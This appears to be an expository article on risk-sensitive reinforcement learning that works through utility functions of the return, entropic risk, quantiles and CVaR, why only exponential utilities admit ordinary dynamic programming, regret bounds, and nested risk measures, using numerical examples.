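# Risk-sensitive objectives in reinforcement learning: maximising nonlinear functions of the return

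## What does an agent maximise when it maximises a function of its return?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent, usually a computer program, can learn to act from numerical rewards. The agent repeatedly observes its situation, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new situation. A standard agent looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total reward, regardless of how widely the total varies. It is therefore indifferent between a sure 50 and a 5% chance of 1,000, which have the same expected value. Most people who face that choice take the 50, as Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) observe in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning studies agents that do prefer one option, because they maximise the expectation of a nonlinear function of the total reward, or some other measure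 of its distribution. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz date the field to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson, who also coined its name.

### The standard problem

Suppose a workshop machine is either working or broken. Running it slowly for a shift earns 4 and leaves it working. Running it fast earns 6 but has a one-half chance of breaking it, after which it stays broken and earns nothing. This is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (working, broken), a set of actions (slow, fast), a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

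A policy picks an action in each state, possibly a different one at each step. The horizon is the number of decisions left before the episode ends. The return, written G, is the sum of the rewards the agent collects in the episode. With two shifts left, the policy "slow, then fast" always has a return of 10. The policy "fast both times" has a return of 12 or 6 with equal probability, which averages 9.

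Many problems also have a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ⋯. Discounting can change which policy is best. At γ = 0.5, the slow start is worth 4 + 3 = 7 and the fast start 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 on average, so an agent that discounts this heavily runs the machine fast from the start.

The value function V gives the expected return from each state onwards under a given policy, or under the best one. For the best policy it satisfies the Bellman equation, which ties the value with h decisions left to the value with one fewer:

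V_h(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · E V_{h−1}(s′) ]

Here s′ is the random next state and E is the expectation. Without discounting, a working machine with one shift left is worth 6 and a wrecked one is worth 0. With two shifts left, slow gives 4 + 6 = 10 and fast gives 6 + ½·6 + ½·0 = 9, so the value is 10 and the best first action is slow. Dynamic programming works backwards from the end in this way, one step at a time. The calculation never requires the amount the machine has already earned.

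### Putting a function around the return

The most direct way to make an agent sensitive to the spread of its return is to choose a utility function f and maximise E f(G), the expected utility of the return G. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) lists several choices of f. If f(x) = x, the agent maximises expected return, as in standard reinforcement learning. If f(x) is minus the distance from x to a target, the agent tries to get a return near the target. If f(x) is 1 when x is above the target and 0 otherwise, E f(G) is the probability that the return exceeds the target, and the objective is called a threshold objective.

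The curvature of f determines the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose an agent can choose between a gamble that pays 16 or 0 with equal probability and a sure 8, which is the gamble's expected value. If f is the square root, which is concave (it flattens as it rises), the sure 8 has utility √8 ≈ 2.83 and the gamble has expected utility ½·4 + ½·0 = 2. Moving from 8 to 16 adds only 1.17 of utility, while moving from 8 to 0 removes 2.83, so the agent prefers the sure amount and is risk-averse. If f is convex, meaning that it steepens as it rises, the agent is risk-seeking. Under f(x) = x², for example, the sure 8 has utility 64 and the gamble has expected utility 128. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (2012) calls risk-averse agents "insurance holders" and risk-seeking agents "lottery players". A convex enough f also changes the agent's behaviour in the workshop.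 An agent that maximises the expected fourth power of the return runs the machine fast from the start, because the average of 12⁴ and 6⁴ is 11,016, while 10⁴ is only 10,000.

A threshold objective fits neither type, because whether the agent gambles depends on the target. If the target is 5, the agent takes the sure 8, which always beats the target, while the gamble does so only half the time. The agent switches to the gamble if the target is 10, since the sure 8 can no longer beat it and the gamble still does half the time.

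Expected utilities have no natural unit, so it helps to convert them back into units of reward. The certainty equivalent of a gamble, f⁻¹(E f(G)), is the guaranteed return that the agent values as much as the gamble. Here it is 2² = 4 for the square-root agent, which is half the gamble's mean, and √128 ≈ 11.3 for the squaring agent.

An agent's risk aversion can also depend on how much it already has. The usual local measure is the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, −f″(x)/f′(x), which measures the curvature of f relative to its slope. For the square root it equals 1/(2x), which falls as the return grows. If the square-root agent has 9 before it meets the gamble, the outcomes become 25 and 9, the expected utility is ½·5 + ½·3 = 4, and the certainty equivalent is 16. The gamble is then worth 7 to the agent, compared with 4 when it starts with nothing. The agent would therefore choose a sure 5 over the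 gamble if it had nothing, but would choose the gamble if it had 9.

### Entropic risk, quantiles and CVaR

If f is an exponential function, the Arrow–Pratt coefficient is the same everywhere, and the certainty equivalent becomes the entropic risk measure:

(1/β) · log E exp(βG)

The number β is the risk coefficient. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) uses a negative β for risk aversion, a positive β for risk seeking, and β = 0 for the mean. At β = −0.1 the gamble is worth 5.09, and at β = +0.1 it is worth 10.91. As β goes to minus infinity, the measure approaches the worst possible outcome, and at β = −1 the gamble is already worth only 0.69. For small β the measure is close to the mean plus β/2 times the variance, an approximation that Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz use to explain what the coefficient does. The gamble's variance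 is 64, so at β = −0.01 the approximation gives 8 − 0.32 = 7.68, which matches the exact value to two decimals. At β = −0.1 it gives 4.8, compared with the exact value of 5.09.

Other measures depend on part of the distribution. The quantile at level α is the smallest number x such that the return is at or below x with probability at least α. People in finance call it value at risk. For the gamble, the 10% quantile is 0 and the 75% quantile is 16. Quantiles and threshold objectives are two ways of posing the same question. Marthe and colleagues give the example of a farmer who fears a poor harvest and can ask either how likely the yield is to fall below 2 tons or how large a yield to count on with 90% confidence.

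Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 10%, the gamble scores 0 because its worst tenth consists entirely of zeros. It would still score 0 if the prize were 16 million, because CVaR at a low α does not depend on how good the better outcomes are. At α = 75%, the worst three quarters consist of a 50% probability of 0 and a 25% probability of 16, so the CVaR is (0.25 × 16)/0.75 = 5.33.

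The table puts the same gamble beside two variants, one with 9 added to both outcomes and one with both outcomes doubled.

| Measure | 16 or 0 | 25 or 9 | 32 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8 | 17 | 16 |
| Certainty equivalent, f = √x | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Certainty equivalent, f = x² | 11.3 | 18.8 | 22.6 |
| Entropic risk measure, β = −0.1 | 5.09 | 14.09 | 6.53 |
| Entropic risk measure, β = +0.1 | 10.91 | 19.91 | 25.47 |
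| Quantile, 10% | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| CVaR, 75% | 5.33 | 14.33 | 10.67 |

Adding 9 to the return raises the entropic measure by exactly 9, so what the agent already holds does not affect which gambles it accepts. This property gives exponential utility its special standing in dynamic programming. As the last column shows, however, doubling the stakes does not double the entropic value, so a β that suits rewards in dollars is wrong for the same rewards in cents. Marthe and colleagues list this drawback as one reason practitioners tend to prefer quantiles and CVaR.

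CVaR is not the expectation of any single fixed f, but it is close to being one. It is the largest value, over all numbers c, of

c + (1/α) · E min(G − c, 0)

For the gamble at α = 75%, the best c is 16, and the formula again gives 16 − 8/0.75 = 5.33. For each fixed c, finding the best policy is an ordinary expected-utility problem with a kinked f, and the remaining step is to find the best c. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz treat the entropic measure and CVaR as two cases of the optimised certainty equivalent: the agent consumes an amount c today, receives the utility of what is left, and chooses c to maximise the sum.

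Papers use different conventions, so copying a coefficient from one paper into another's formula can reverse the agent's attitude to risk. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give the risk coefficient the opposite sign, with positive meaning risk-averse, and write CVaR as a loss. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) defines CVaR so that level 0 is the worst case and level 1 is the mean, while *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reverses the two levels.

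### Three objectives that look alike

So far we have applied f to the whole return before taking the expectation. This is easy to confuse with applying f to each reward, which gives the expected sum of f(reward), or to the expected return, which gives f(E G).

Suppose f is again the square root, there is no discounting, and two deterministic policies collect rewards of 4 then 0 and 2 then 2. Under f(G) they tie, since each scores √4 = 2. If f is instead applied to each reward before summing, the first policy scores √4 + √0 = 2 and the second scores √2 + √2 ≈ 2.83. This second objective gives a higher score to rewards spread evenly over time, which is different from risk aversion because neither policy carries any risk.

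Transforming each reward separately can also miss risk. Suppose one coin toss determines the rewards in two rounds. Under policy A, heads gives a reward of 4 in both rounds and tails gives 0 in both. Under policy B, heads gives 4 then 0 and tails gives 0 then 4. Policy A returns 8 or 0, while policy B always returns 4. The expected sum of the square roots of the rewards is 2 for both policies, but E √G is 1.41 for A and 2 for B, so only the objective on the whole return distinguishes the safe policy from the risky one. However, *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) recommends transforming each reward where a single moment's reward matters in its own right, for example to penalise a combination of conditions that is dangerous the instant it occurs.

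Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that in general no choice of per-step reward has a return equal to f(G). If γ is at least 0.5 and the returns of two reward functions rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions the same way, then one return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. A return equal to the square root, logarithm or exponential of the old one would rank all sequences the same way without being such a copy, so no reward can produce it. Their intuition, which the agent with 9 in hand also illustrates, is that whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on past winnings, which a reward on the present state and action cannot reflect.

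The theorem sets a strict standard, though, because it requires agreement on all sequences, including those that a particular environment makes impossible. Skalse and Abate point out that in a tree-shaped environment, where each state can be reached by only one path, a suitable reward can exist, but specifying it requires knowing the environment in detail beforehand. They also show that any single deterministic, stationary policy (one that uses the same rule at every step) is optimal under some reward. They reject this weaker standard because learning algorithms rarely reach the optimum, so a reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly.

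For an ordinary return and an increasing f, the remaining placement, f(E G), changes the scores of policies but not their ranking, because the policy with the higher expected return also has the higher f(E G). If f is the square root, the 16-or-0 gamble scores √8 and a sure 7 scores √7, so the agent takes the gamble, as a risk-neutral agent would.

This changes when the reward is a list of numbers, one per objective, and f combines them. *AETDICE* (2026) gives a two-objective example in which f adds the logarithms of the two returns. Returns of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) for three actions reproduce its figures. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the two lopsided actions gives average returns of (5, 5), so f(E G) = log 25, better than the balanced action's log 16. But every episode ends at (9, 1) or (1, 9), so E f(G) is only log 9, worse than the balanced action's log 16. Which objective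 is right depends on whether the average return matters to the user. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) assigns f(E G) to users who benefit from many runs of a policy and E f(G) to those who get a single run. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a patient who has only one course of treatment and so doesn't benefit from a good average over many.

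For a single reward signal, E f(G) is the objective that expresses an attitude to the total return, and it brings two difficulties. The first is how to solve it. The Bellman equation splits the return into the next reward plus everything after it, but a nonlinear f of that sum does not split the same way: √(9 + 16) is 5, while √9 + √16 is 7. If the best action depends on the reward already collected, the current state may not be enough to choose it. The second difficulty is that an agent with an unchanging f may accept a gamble at one moment and refuse the same gamble at another, because discounting changes how large a later gamble is relative to the rest of the return, and the number of decisions left changes how much can still be won or lost afterwards.

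## For which functions does ordinary dynamic programming work?

Dynamic programming has to choose the best last action without using the reward the agent has already earned. This works under the standard objective, because past reward adds the same amount to the value of every action. If f is nonlinear, past reward can change which action is best.

Suppose f is the square root and the last choice is between a sure 4 and an even chance of 0 or 9. If the agent has earned nothing so far, the sure 4 has utility √4 = 2 and the gamble has expected utility ½·0 + ½·3 = 1.5, so the agent takes the sure 4. If it has already earned 16, the sure option brings the return to 20, with utility √20 ≈ 4.472. The gamble brings it to 16 or 25, with expected utility ½·4 + ½·5 = 4.5, so the agent takes the gamble. The two options tie when past earnings are 6.125.

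If an earlier round pays 0 or 16 with equal probability and leads to the same final state either way, a policy that depends only on the present state must treat the two cases alike. Its expected utility is 3.236 if it always takes the sure 4, 3 if it always gambles, and somewhere in between if it randomises. An agent that remembers the first round can take the sure 4 after a 0 and the gamble after a 16, which gives 3.25. So no policy that depends only on the present state is optimal. The loss is small here (certainty equivalents of 10.47 and 10.56), but the Bellman equation cannot recover it, because it stores only the expected utility of future reward for each state, which does not determine the expected utility of past and future reward together.

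Convex functions have the same problem. Suppose f(x) = x² and the sure option is 5 instead of 4. An agent that has collected no reward so far prefers the gamble (an expected f of 40.5 against 25), but one that has already collected 16 narrowly prefers the sure 5 (441 against 440.5).

### Why the exponential is different

The exponential function turns sums into products. If the agent has already collected w and the rest of its return is a random amount X, then

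E exp(β(w + X)) = exp(βw) · E exp(βX)

The factor exp(βw) is positive and the same for every option, so it cannot change their order. At β = −0.1, which makes the agent risk-averse, the gamble between 0 and 9 has a certainty equivalent of −10 · log(½ + ½e^(−0.9)) ≈ 3.52. With 16 already earned, the certainty equivalent of the total is 19.52, exactly 16 more. The agent therefore takes the sure 4 whatever it has earned. At β = +0.1 the gamble's certainty equivalent is 5.48, so the agent always takes the gamble. The agent is indifferent between the two at about β = −0.05.

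Since past reward drops out, a Bellman equation exists on the original states. Write W_h(s) for the expected value of exp(βG) from state s with h decisions left, under the best policy, and set W_0 = 1. For positive β,

W_h(s) = max over actions a of [ exp(βr(s, a)) · E W_{h−1}(s′) ]

For negative β the maximum becomes a minimum, because a higher return then makes the exponential smaller. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, call this the exponential Bellman equation. The reward now multiplies the value of what follows instead of adding to it. Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives an equivalent equation in units of reward:

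V_h(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + (1/β) · log E exp(βV_{h−1}(s′)) ]

This is the standard undiscounted Bellman equation with the entropic risk measure in place of the expectation.

In the workshop with two shifts left, starting slowly still gives 10 for certain. At β = 0.3, starting fast gives 6 plus the certainty equivalent of an even chance of 6 or 0, which is 4.20. The total is 10.20, so the agent starts fast. At β = 0.1 the total is only 9.44, so the agent starts slowly. Its choice changes at about β = 0.24.

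In 1972 Howard and Matheson solved the planning problem for exponential utility with an equation of this kind, as Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) note in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*. An agent that does not know the transition probabilities can learn the values from experience. Q-learning, a standard algorithm for this, keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state and moves it a little towards every new observation. In 2002 Vivek Borkar published a version for exponential utility, which averages the exponentials of the old estimate and the new observation, then takes the logarithm.

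### Why there are no other exceptions

Marthe and colleagues prove that the only measures of the return distribution that backward calculation can optimise in every undiscounted, finite-horizon problem are the expectation, the exponential utilities, and any measure that ranks distributions in the same order as one of these. The proof assumes that the measure changes only slightly when the distribution shifts slightly.

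The proof considers an idealised dynamic programming algorithm that has as much information as possible. At each state, the algorithm stores the entire distribution of future return for each action, picks the action whose distribution scores highest on the chosen measure, and passes that distribution back to earlier states. If this algorithm can fail, a Bellman equation that stores less information cannot do better. The algorithm finds the best policy in every problem only if the measure has two properties.

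The translation property requires that adding the same constant to two distributions never reverses their order. If some constant does reverse it, the algorithm chooses wrongly in a problem where the agent first receives that constant and then chooses between the two distributions, because it makes the choice as if the constant were absent. The square root lacks this property, as the choice between the sure 4 and the gamble showed. A threshold objective also lacks it. The agent with a target of 10 chose the 16-or-0 gamble over a sure 8, but it prefers the sure 8 if it already has 5.

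The independence property requires a measure to rank two distributions in the same order after each is mixed, with the same probability, with the same third distribution. CVaR violates this. For example, the mean of the worst half of outcomes is 4 for the sure 4 and 0 for the even gamble between 0 and 9. Now suppose a coin is tossed first, and the agent makes this choice on heads but receives 20 on tails. The worst half of outcomes is now everything that happens on heads, so the sure option scores 4 and the gamble scores 4.5. The algorithm still chooses the sure 4, because it settles the choice before it considers the coin. The agent's past reward is zero in both cases, so the error comes entirely from the 20 it could have received on tails.

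The rest of the proof combines the two properties. By a classical theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, any continuous measure with the independence property ranks distributions by the expectation of some function f. It remains to find the functions that also have the translation property. Let φ(h) be the certainty equivalent of an even chance of 0 or h. If adding x to every outcome never changes the agent's preferences, then the sure amount x + φ(h) must be exactly as good as an even chance of x or x + h:

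f(x + φ(h)) = ½f(x) + ½f(x + h), for every x and h

Differentiating twice with respect to h and then setting h = 0 gives

f″(x) = 4φ″(0) · f′(x)

Since 4φ″(0) does not depend on x, the ratio f″/f′ is constant, and so is the Arrow–Pratt coefficient. If the coefficient is zero, f is a straight line. Otherwise, f is an exponential, up to rescaling and shifting. The derivation assumes that f is twice differentiable, and Marthe and colleagues cover other continuous functions with a brief approximation argument.

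The theorem does not apply directly to quantiles, because they can jump when a distribution changes slightly. Marthe and colleagues note that the algorithm still cannot optimise quantiles, because they lack the independence property. The theorem also does not rule out dynamic programming on an enlarged problem, such as one that adds past reward to the state, though the researchers say the resulting algorithms need much more computation. With discounting, the exception for exponential functions no longer holds in its simple form, because the effective β changes from step to step.

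### What the full return distribution adds

The idealised algorithm in the proof is a form of distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole distribution of the return instead of only its mean. According to the theorem, every continuous objective that this algorithm can optimise exactly already has its own Bellman equation, so the extra information does not make more of these objectives exactly solvable.

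The distribution is more useful for evaluating a fixed policy, which is an easier task than finding the best one. Some functions that dynamic programming cannot optimise are nevertheless easy to evaluate. For f(x) = x², the expansion

E (r + X)² = r² + 2r · E X + E X²

shows that it is enough to carry the mean and the mean square backwards together. The same approach works for higher powers, and for powers multiplied by an exponential. It does not settle which action to take, since the action with the highest mean square may have a lower mean, and how much the mean matters depends on what the agent has already earned.

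Quantiles and CVaR belong to no known finite set of statistics that dynamic programming can carry backwards in this way. For these, a distributional method gives an approximation. It represents each distribution by N equally likely values, and rounds the result to N values again after every backward step. Marthe and colleagues prove that the rounding errors at most add up. If the rewards at each step span a range of Δ and the episode has H steps, the error in an expected utility or a CVaR is at most

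L · H² · Δ / (2N)

where L measures how steep the chosen function can be. For CVaR at level α, L is 1/α. For exponential utility L itself grows exponentially with the range of the return, so the guarantee quickly loses its value.

They tested the bound on a chain of 70 states in which every step pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, using N = 1,000. The measured distance between the true and approximate distributions was about half the theoretical bound, and the CVaR error grew with the square of the horizon, as predicted. The bound can still be too loose for practical use. For the 10% CVaR over all 70 steps, the error bound is 24.5, while the return lies between 0 and 70.

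Some practical systems nevertheless choose actions by applying CVaR or a similar measure to a learned distribution. Marthe and colleagues point out that these systems are not guaranteed to find the policy that is best by that measure. In some experiments, however, choosing actions this way raised expected returns or sped up learning, perhaps because it changed how the agents explored.

### When exponential values are infinite

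With a finite number of states, actions and steps, only finitely many sequences of events are possible, so every expected utility is finite. Without a fixed horizon or discounting, expected exponential utility can be infinite even in simple problems.

*Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* gives an example in which the expected utility is minus infinity. An agent repeatedly tries to reach a goal. Each attempt has reward −1 and succeeds with probability one half, so the agent reaches the goal with probability one and its expected return is −2. Let f(x) = −(½)^x, which is exponential utility with β = −log 2 ≈ −0.69. Succeeding on attempt t has probability 1/2^t and utility −2^t, so each possible t contributes −1 to the expected utility, and the sum is minus infinity. A second action has the same chance of success but reward −2 per attempt. It is clearly worse, but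 its expected utility is also minus infinity, so maximising expected utility gives no reason to prefer the first.

The problem arises when the exponential penalty for further failures grows at least as fast as their probability shrinks. At a cost of 1 per attempt, the expected utility is finite only if ½ · exp(−β) is less than 1, so β must be above about −0.693. The agent treats the task as equivalent to a sure cost of 3.09 at β = −0.5 and about 8.3 at β = −0.69. At or below the limit, the equivalent cost is infinite. At a cost of 2 per attempt, the limit is β ≈ −0.35.

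More generally, if no reward is negative, a risk-averse agent's expected utility is always finite, because its exponential utility levels off as the return grows. For a risk-seeking agent, there is a further condition that no policy has infinite expected utility. If no reward is positive, a risk-seeking agent's expected utility is always finite, but a risk-averse agent needs at least one policy whose expected utility is finite from every state. In all these cases, some policy that uses one fixed rule at every step is optimal.

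A mixture of positive and negative rewards can leave the value undefined. If an agent's rewards alternate forever between +1 and −1, its running total switches between 1 and 0, and its expected utility does not converge.

### What it costs to learn an exponential objective

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent also has to gather enough experience to find a good policy. Its performance is usually measured by regret, the total gap over K episodes between the value of the best policy and the values of the policies the agent used. The results below assume S states, A actions, H steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1. Let b = |β|.

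In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020) gave the first regret bounds for exponential utility with unknown transitions. Their two algorithms add a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions so that the agent explores them. Regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but the upper bound contains a factor exponential in bH². They also proved that any algorithm whose regret grows at this rate must have regret with a factor exponential in bH/2. The entropic value lies between 0 and H, as the expected return does, so this factor does not come from measuring the objective on a larger scale.

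In 2021, Fei and colleagues traced much of the gap between the two exponents to the form of the Bellman equation in the earlier analysis. That analysis tracked errors in the value V. Each step back through the episode could multiply the error by exp(bH), so H steps could multiply it by exp(bH²). In the exponential Bellman equation, a step multiplies the error in exp(βV) only by exp(βr), where r is that step's reward. Since r is at most 1, H steps multiply the error by at most exp(bH). Fei and colleagues also shrank the exploration bonus towards the end of the episode, where less reward remains.

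Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, closed the remaining gap in the leading term, up to logarithmic factors. Their bound depends on the variance of exp(βG) relative to the square of its mean, which is smaller than the worst-case range that earlier analyses used. For H = 10, the table shows only the factor that depends on β, scaled to remove separate powers of H. The last row assumes the largest possible return is also 10.

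| Bound on regret | Factor | b = 0.1 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper, Fei and colleagues, 2020 | (exp(3bH²) − 1) / (bH²) | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.9 × 10¹²⁸ |
| Lower, Fei and colleagues, 2020 | (exp(bH/2) − 1) / (bH) | 0.65 | 14.7 |
| Upper, Fei and colleagues, 2021 | (exp(bH) − 1) / (bH) | 1.72 | 2,203 |
| Upper and lower, Essakine and Vernade | (exp(bH/2) − exp(−bH/2)) / (bH) | 1.04 | 14.8 |

The remaining exponential factor comes from rare events. In the hardest problems for a risk-seeking agent, a large return occurs with probability about exp(−bH), but the objective gives it weight about exp(bH), so the event still matters. The agent must see such events several times to identify the best action. For a risk-averse agent, the rare events are failures. At b = 0.5 and H = 20, they occur about once in 22,000 episodes.

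Essakine and Vernade also show that the exponent depends on the largest return an episode can produce, which may be far below H. If a 100-step episode can give at most a single reward of 1, the exponent is based on 1, not 100. The number of episodes needed to identify a nearly optimal policy grows with the square of the factor in the last row of the table. The earlier upper bound on this number grew like exp(2bH). Essakine and Vernade's bound grows like exp(bH) at worst, which matches the lower bound. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes their guarantees as tight.

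By these formulas, moderate risk aversion takes little extra data to learn, but extreme risk aversion takes far more. If the largest possible return is 16, an agent with β = −0.1 needs about 1.2 times as many episodes in the worst case as a risk-neutral agent, ignoring constants and logarithms. At β = −1, where the agent considers almost nothing but the worst outcome, it needs about 35,000 times as many.

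CVaR has the opposite trade-off. Essakine and Vernade note that the data needed for learning can grow only polynomially as the tail becomes smaller, though the guarantees require extra assumptions about the return distribution. Optimising CVaR directly usually requires a larger state and a search over an additional variable, while the entropic objective keeps the original states.

### Can an ordinary reward express the same goal?

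Another way to avoid these difficulties would be to find a new reward on the same states, so that an agent maximising the expected sum of the new reward behaves like one maximising E f(G). The idea has some appeal because, according to the reward hypothesis associated with Richard Sutton, every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward.

Skalse and Abate's theorem rules this out for nonlinear f if the new reward must preserve the ranking of all conceivable sequences and the discount factor stays fixed. They reach similar conclusions for two other kinds of goal. When an agent has several rewards, a single reward can generally reproduce only objectives that add them up with fixed weights. An ordinary reward also generally cannot express goals about what the agent could do, such as always being able to return to its starting point, because these depend on options it may never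 use.

The exponential seems to present a puzzle here. The theorem covers it along with every other nonlinear f, and yet it has a Bellman equation on the original states. The explanation is that the theorem keeps γ fixed. Suppose instead that the discount may depend on the reward just received. For a risk-averse agent with β < 0 and no negative rewards, replace each reward r by 1 − exp(βr), and multiply everything that follows by exp(βr), which lies between 0 and 1. Two rewards then add up to

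(1 − exp(βr₁)) + exp(βr₁) · (1 − exp(βr₂)) = 1 − exp(β(r₁ + r₂))

and longer sequences work the same way. Maximising the expected value of this sum is the same as maximising exponential utility. With β = −0.1 and rewards of 16 and 9, both sides equal 0.918. For a risk-seeking agent the multiplier exceeds 1 whenever the reward is positive, so it no longer works as a discount, but the algebra still holds over a finite horizon.

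No other nonlinear f allows this. With a variable discount, f would have to satisfy f(r + x) = A(r) + B(r) · f(x) for every reward r and every later return x. Differentiating with respect to x gives f′(r + x) = B(r) · f′(x), which again makes the ratio f″/f′ constant. The linear and exponential functions are therefore the only increasing solutions, as in the theorem on dynamic programming.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) ask when an ordinary reward can represent an agent's preferences. Their first four axioms are those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, applied to probability distributions over histories. The agent can compare any two distributions, and its preferences contain no cycles and satisfy independence and continuity. These axioms ensure that the agent maximises the expectation of some utility over histories. A fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference,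 ensures that this utility splits into a reward for the first step and a discounted utility for the rest of the history.

Without discounting, the fifth axiom takes a first step t and two possible continuations, A and B, and requires the agent to be indifferent between two coin tosses. The first gives either t followed by A, or B alone. The second gives either t followed by B, or A alone. Suppose t pays 16, A pays 9 and B pays 0. The first toss then gives a return of 25 or 0, and the second gives 16 or 9. Both average 12.5, so a risk-neutral agent is indifferent. The square-root agent has an expected utility of 2.5 from the first and 3.5 from the second, so it prefers the second.

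An agent that maximises E f(G) with a nonlinear f satisfies the first four axioms, because it maximises an expected utility over histories, but it violates the fifth, because the value it places on a continuation depends on the reward already received. With a fixed discount, the exponential violates the fifth axiom too. A more general version of the axiom lets the discount depend on the step, and risk-averse exponential utility satisfies it when rewards are nonnegative. CVaR violates independence, one of the first four axioms, so it is not the expectation of any fixed utility over histories.

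Whether this counts against the reward hypothesis depends on whether the fifth axiom is reasonable. Someone playing for real money may well prefer the coin toss that pays 16 or 9 to the one that pays 25 or 0, and that preference is consistent. The axiom holds for agents that care only about average totals, and imposing it on everyone assumes that nobody is averse to risk in the return.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of specifying an agent's objective by the policy rankings each can produce. Maximising E f(G) includes ordinary rewards as a special case and can produce rankings that they cannot, but it cannot express every objective. For example, a user may want the average return, not the return of each episode, to be close to a target. That objective has the form f(E G),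 where f peaks at the target, and it can favour a policy that mixes high and low returns over one that always misses by a little. They find that none of the 17 approaches is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current methods.

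## What changes when the nonlinearity is applied at every step?

An agent can optimise many nonlinear objectives by adding a stock, a running record of past reward, to its state, but this enlarges the state space. Many algorithms keep the original states and put the nonlinearity inside the backup, the update that revises a state's value from the next reward and the next state's value. Most of these algorithms optimise a nested objective, which applies a risk measure at each step to the value of what follows instead of to the total return. The two approaches often lead to different actions.

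### A utility on the prediction error

The gap between Q-learning's old estimate and a new observation is the prediction error, also known as the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

A positive error means that things went better than expected. Standard Q-learning adds a fraction η of this error to the estimate. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, first pass the error through an increasing function u:

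Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · u(δ)

The estimate stops drifting when the pushes up and down balance, so the fixed point satisfies E u(δ) = 0. One choice of u, which Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed in 2002, multiplies positive errors by 1 − κ and negative errors by 1 + κ. With κ = 0.5, gains have weight 0.5 and losses have weight 1.5. If a single fair toss pays 0 or 1, its value v solves

½ · 0.5 · (1 − v) = ½ · 1.5 · v

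which gives v = 0.25. At that value a win pushes the estimate up by 0.5 × 0.75 and a loss pushes it down by 1.5 × 0.25, which are the same amount. With the weights swapped, the toss is worth 0.75 and the agent is risk-seeking.

Weighting the errors differs from applying a utility to each reward. If nothing is random, the error shrinks to zero and the agent learns the ordinary sum of rewards, so the weights affect the learned value only under uncertainty. That value also shifts and scales with the rewards. The gamble between 16 and 0 is worth 4, adding 9 to both outcomes makes it worth 13, and doubling both outcomes makes it worth 8. The entropic measure shifts in the same way when a constant is added, but it does not scale in proportion when the outcomes are doubled.

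Shen and colleagues show what the agent maximises. For any random amount X, let m(X) be the number that solves E u(X − m) = 0. The algorithm maximises

m(R₁ + γ · m(R₂ + γ · m(R₃ + ⋯)))

where each m uses only what the agent knows at that step. For two undiscounted tosses this gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Applying m once to the total, which is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, gives 0.67. An agent that learns from weighted errors therefore prefers a sure 0.6 to the two tosses, while an agent that judges the total by the same measure prefers the tosses.

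If u(δ) = (exp(βδ) − 1)/β, the fixed point is the entropic Bellman equation, so without discounting the nested and whole-return values coincide.

Shen and colleagues prove that the estimates converge with probability one if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, and the slope of u stays between two positive bounds. The exponential doesn't meet the last condition, so they cut it off at large errors. They developed the method partly to model people, and it fitted people's choices in an investment game better than standard Q-learning did.

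### Nested risk measures

A more direct route is to replace the expectation in the Bellman equation by a risk measure ρ:

V(s) = max over actions a of ρ[ r + γV(s′) ]

The right-hand side is the update, and a fixed point is a value function that the update leaves unchanged. For CVaR with γ below 1, each update shrinks the distance between any two value functions to at most γ times its previous value, so repeated updates converge to a single fixed point. Some policy that uses only the current state is then optimal. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) credits this result to a 2010 paper by Andrzej Ruszczyński. *Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods* (Kose and Ruszczynski, 2020) later gave a learning version, proved that it converges with probability one, and tested it on a transportation problem.

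Applying CVaR at every step can give a value far from the CVaR of the return. Suppose two fair tosses each pay 0 or 1, without discounting. The worst half of the outcomes is split equally between totals of 0 and 1, so the CVaR of the return at the 50% level is 0.5. The nested calculation starts with the second toss and values it at 0, because its worst half pays 0. That leaves only the first toss's payoff of 0 or 1, whose worst half is also 0. The nested CVaR is therefore 0, the same as if both tosses were certain to pay 0.

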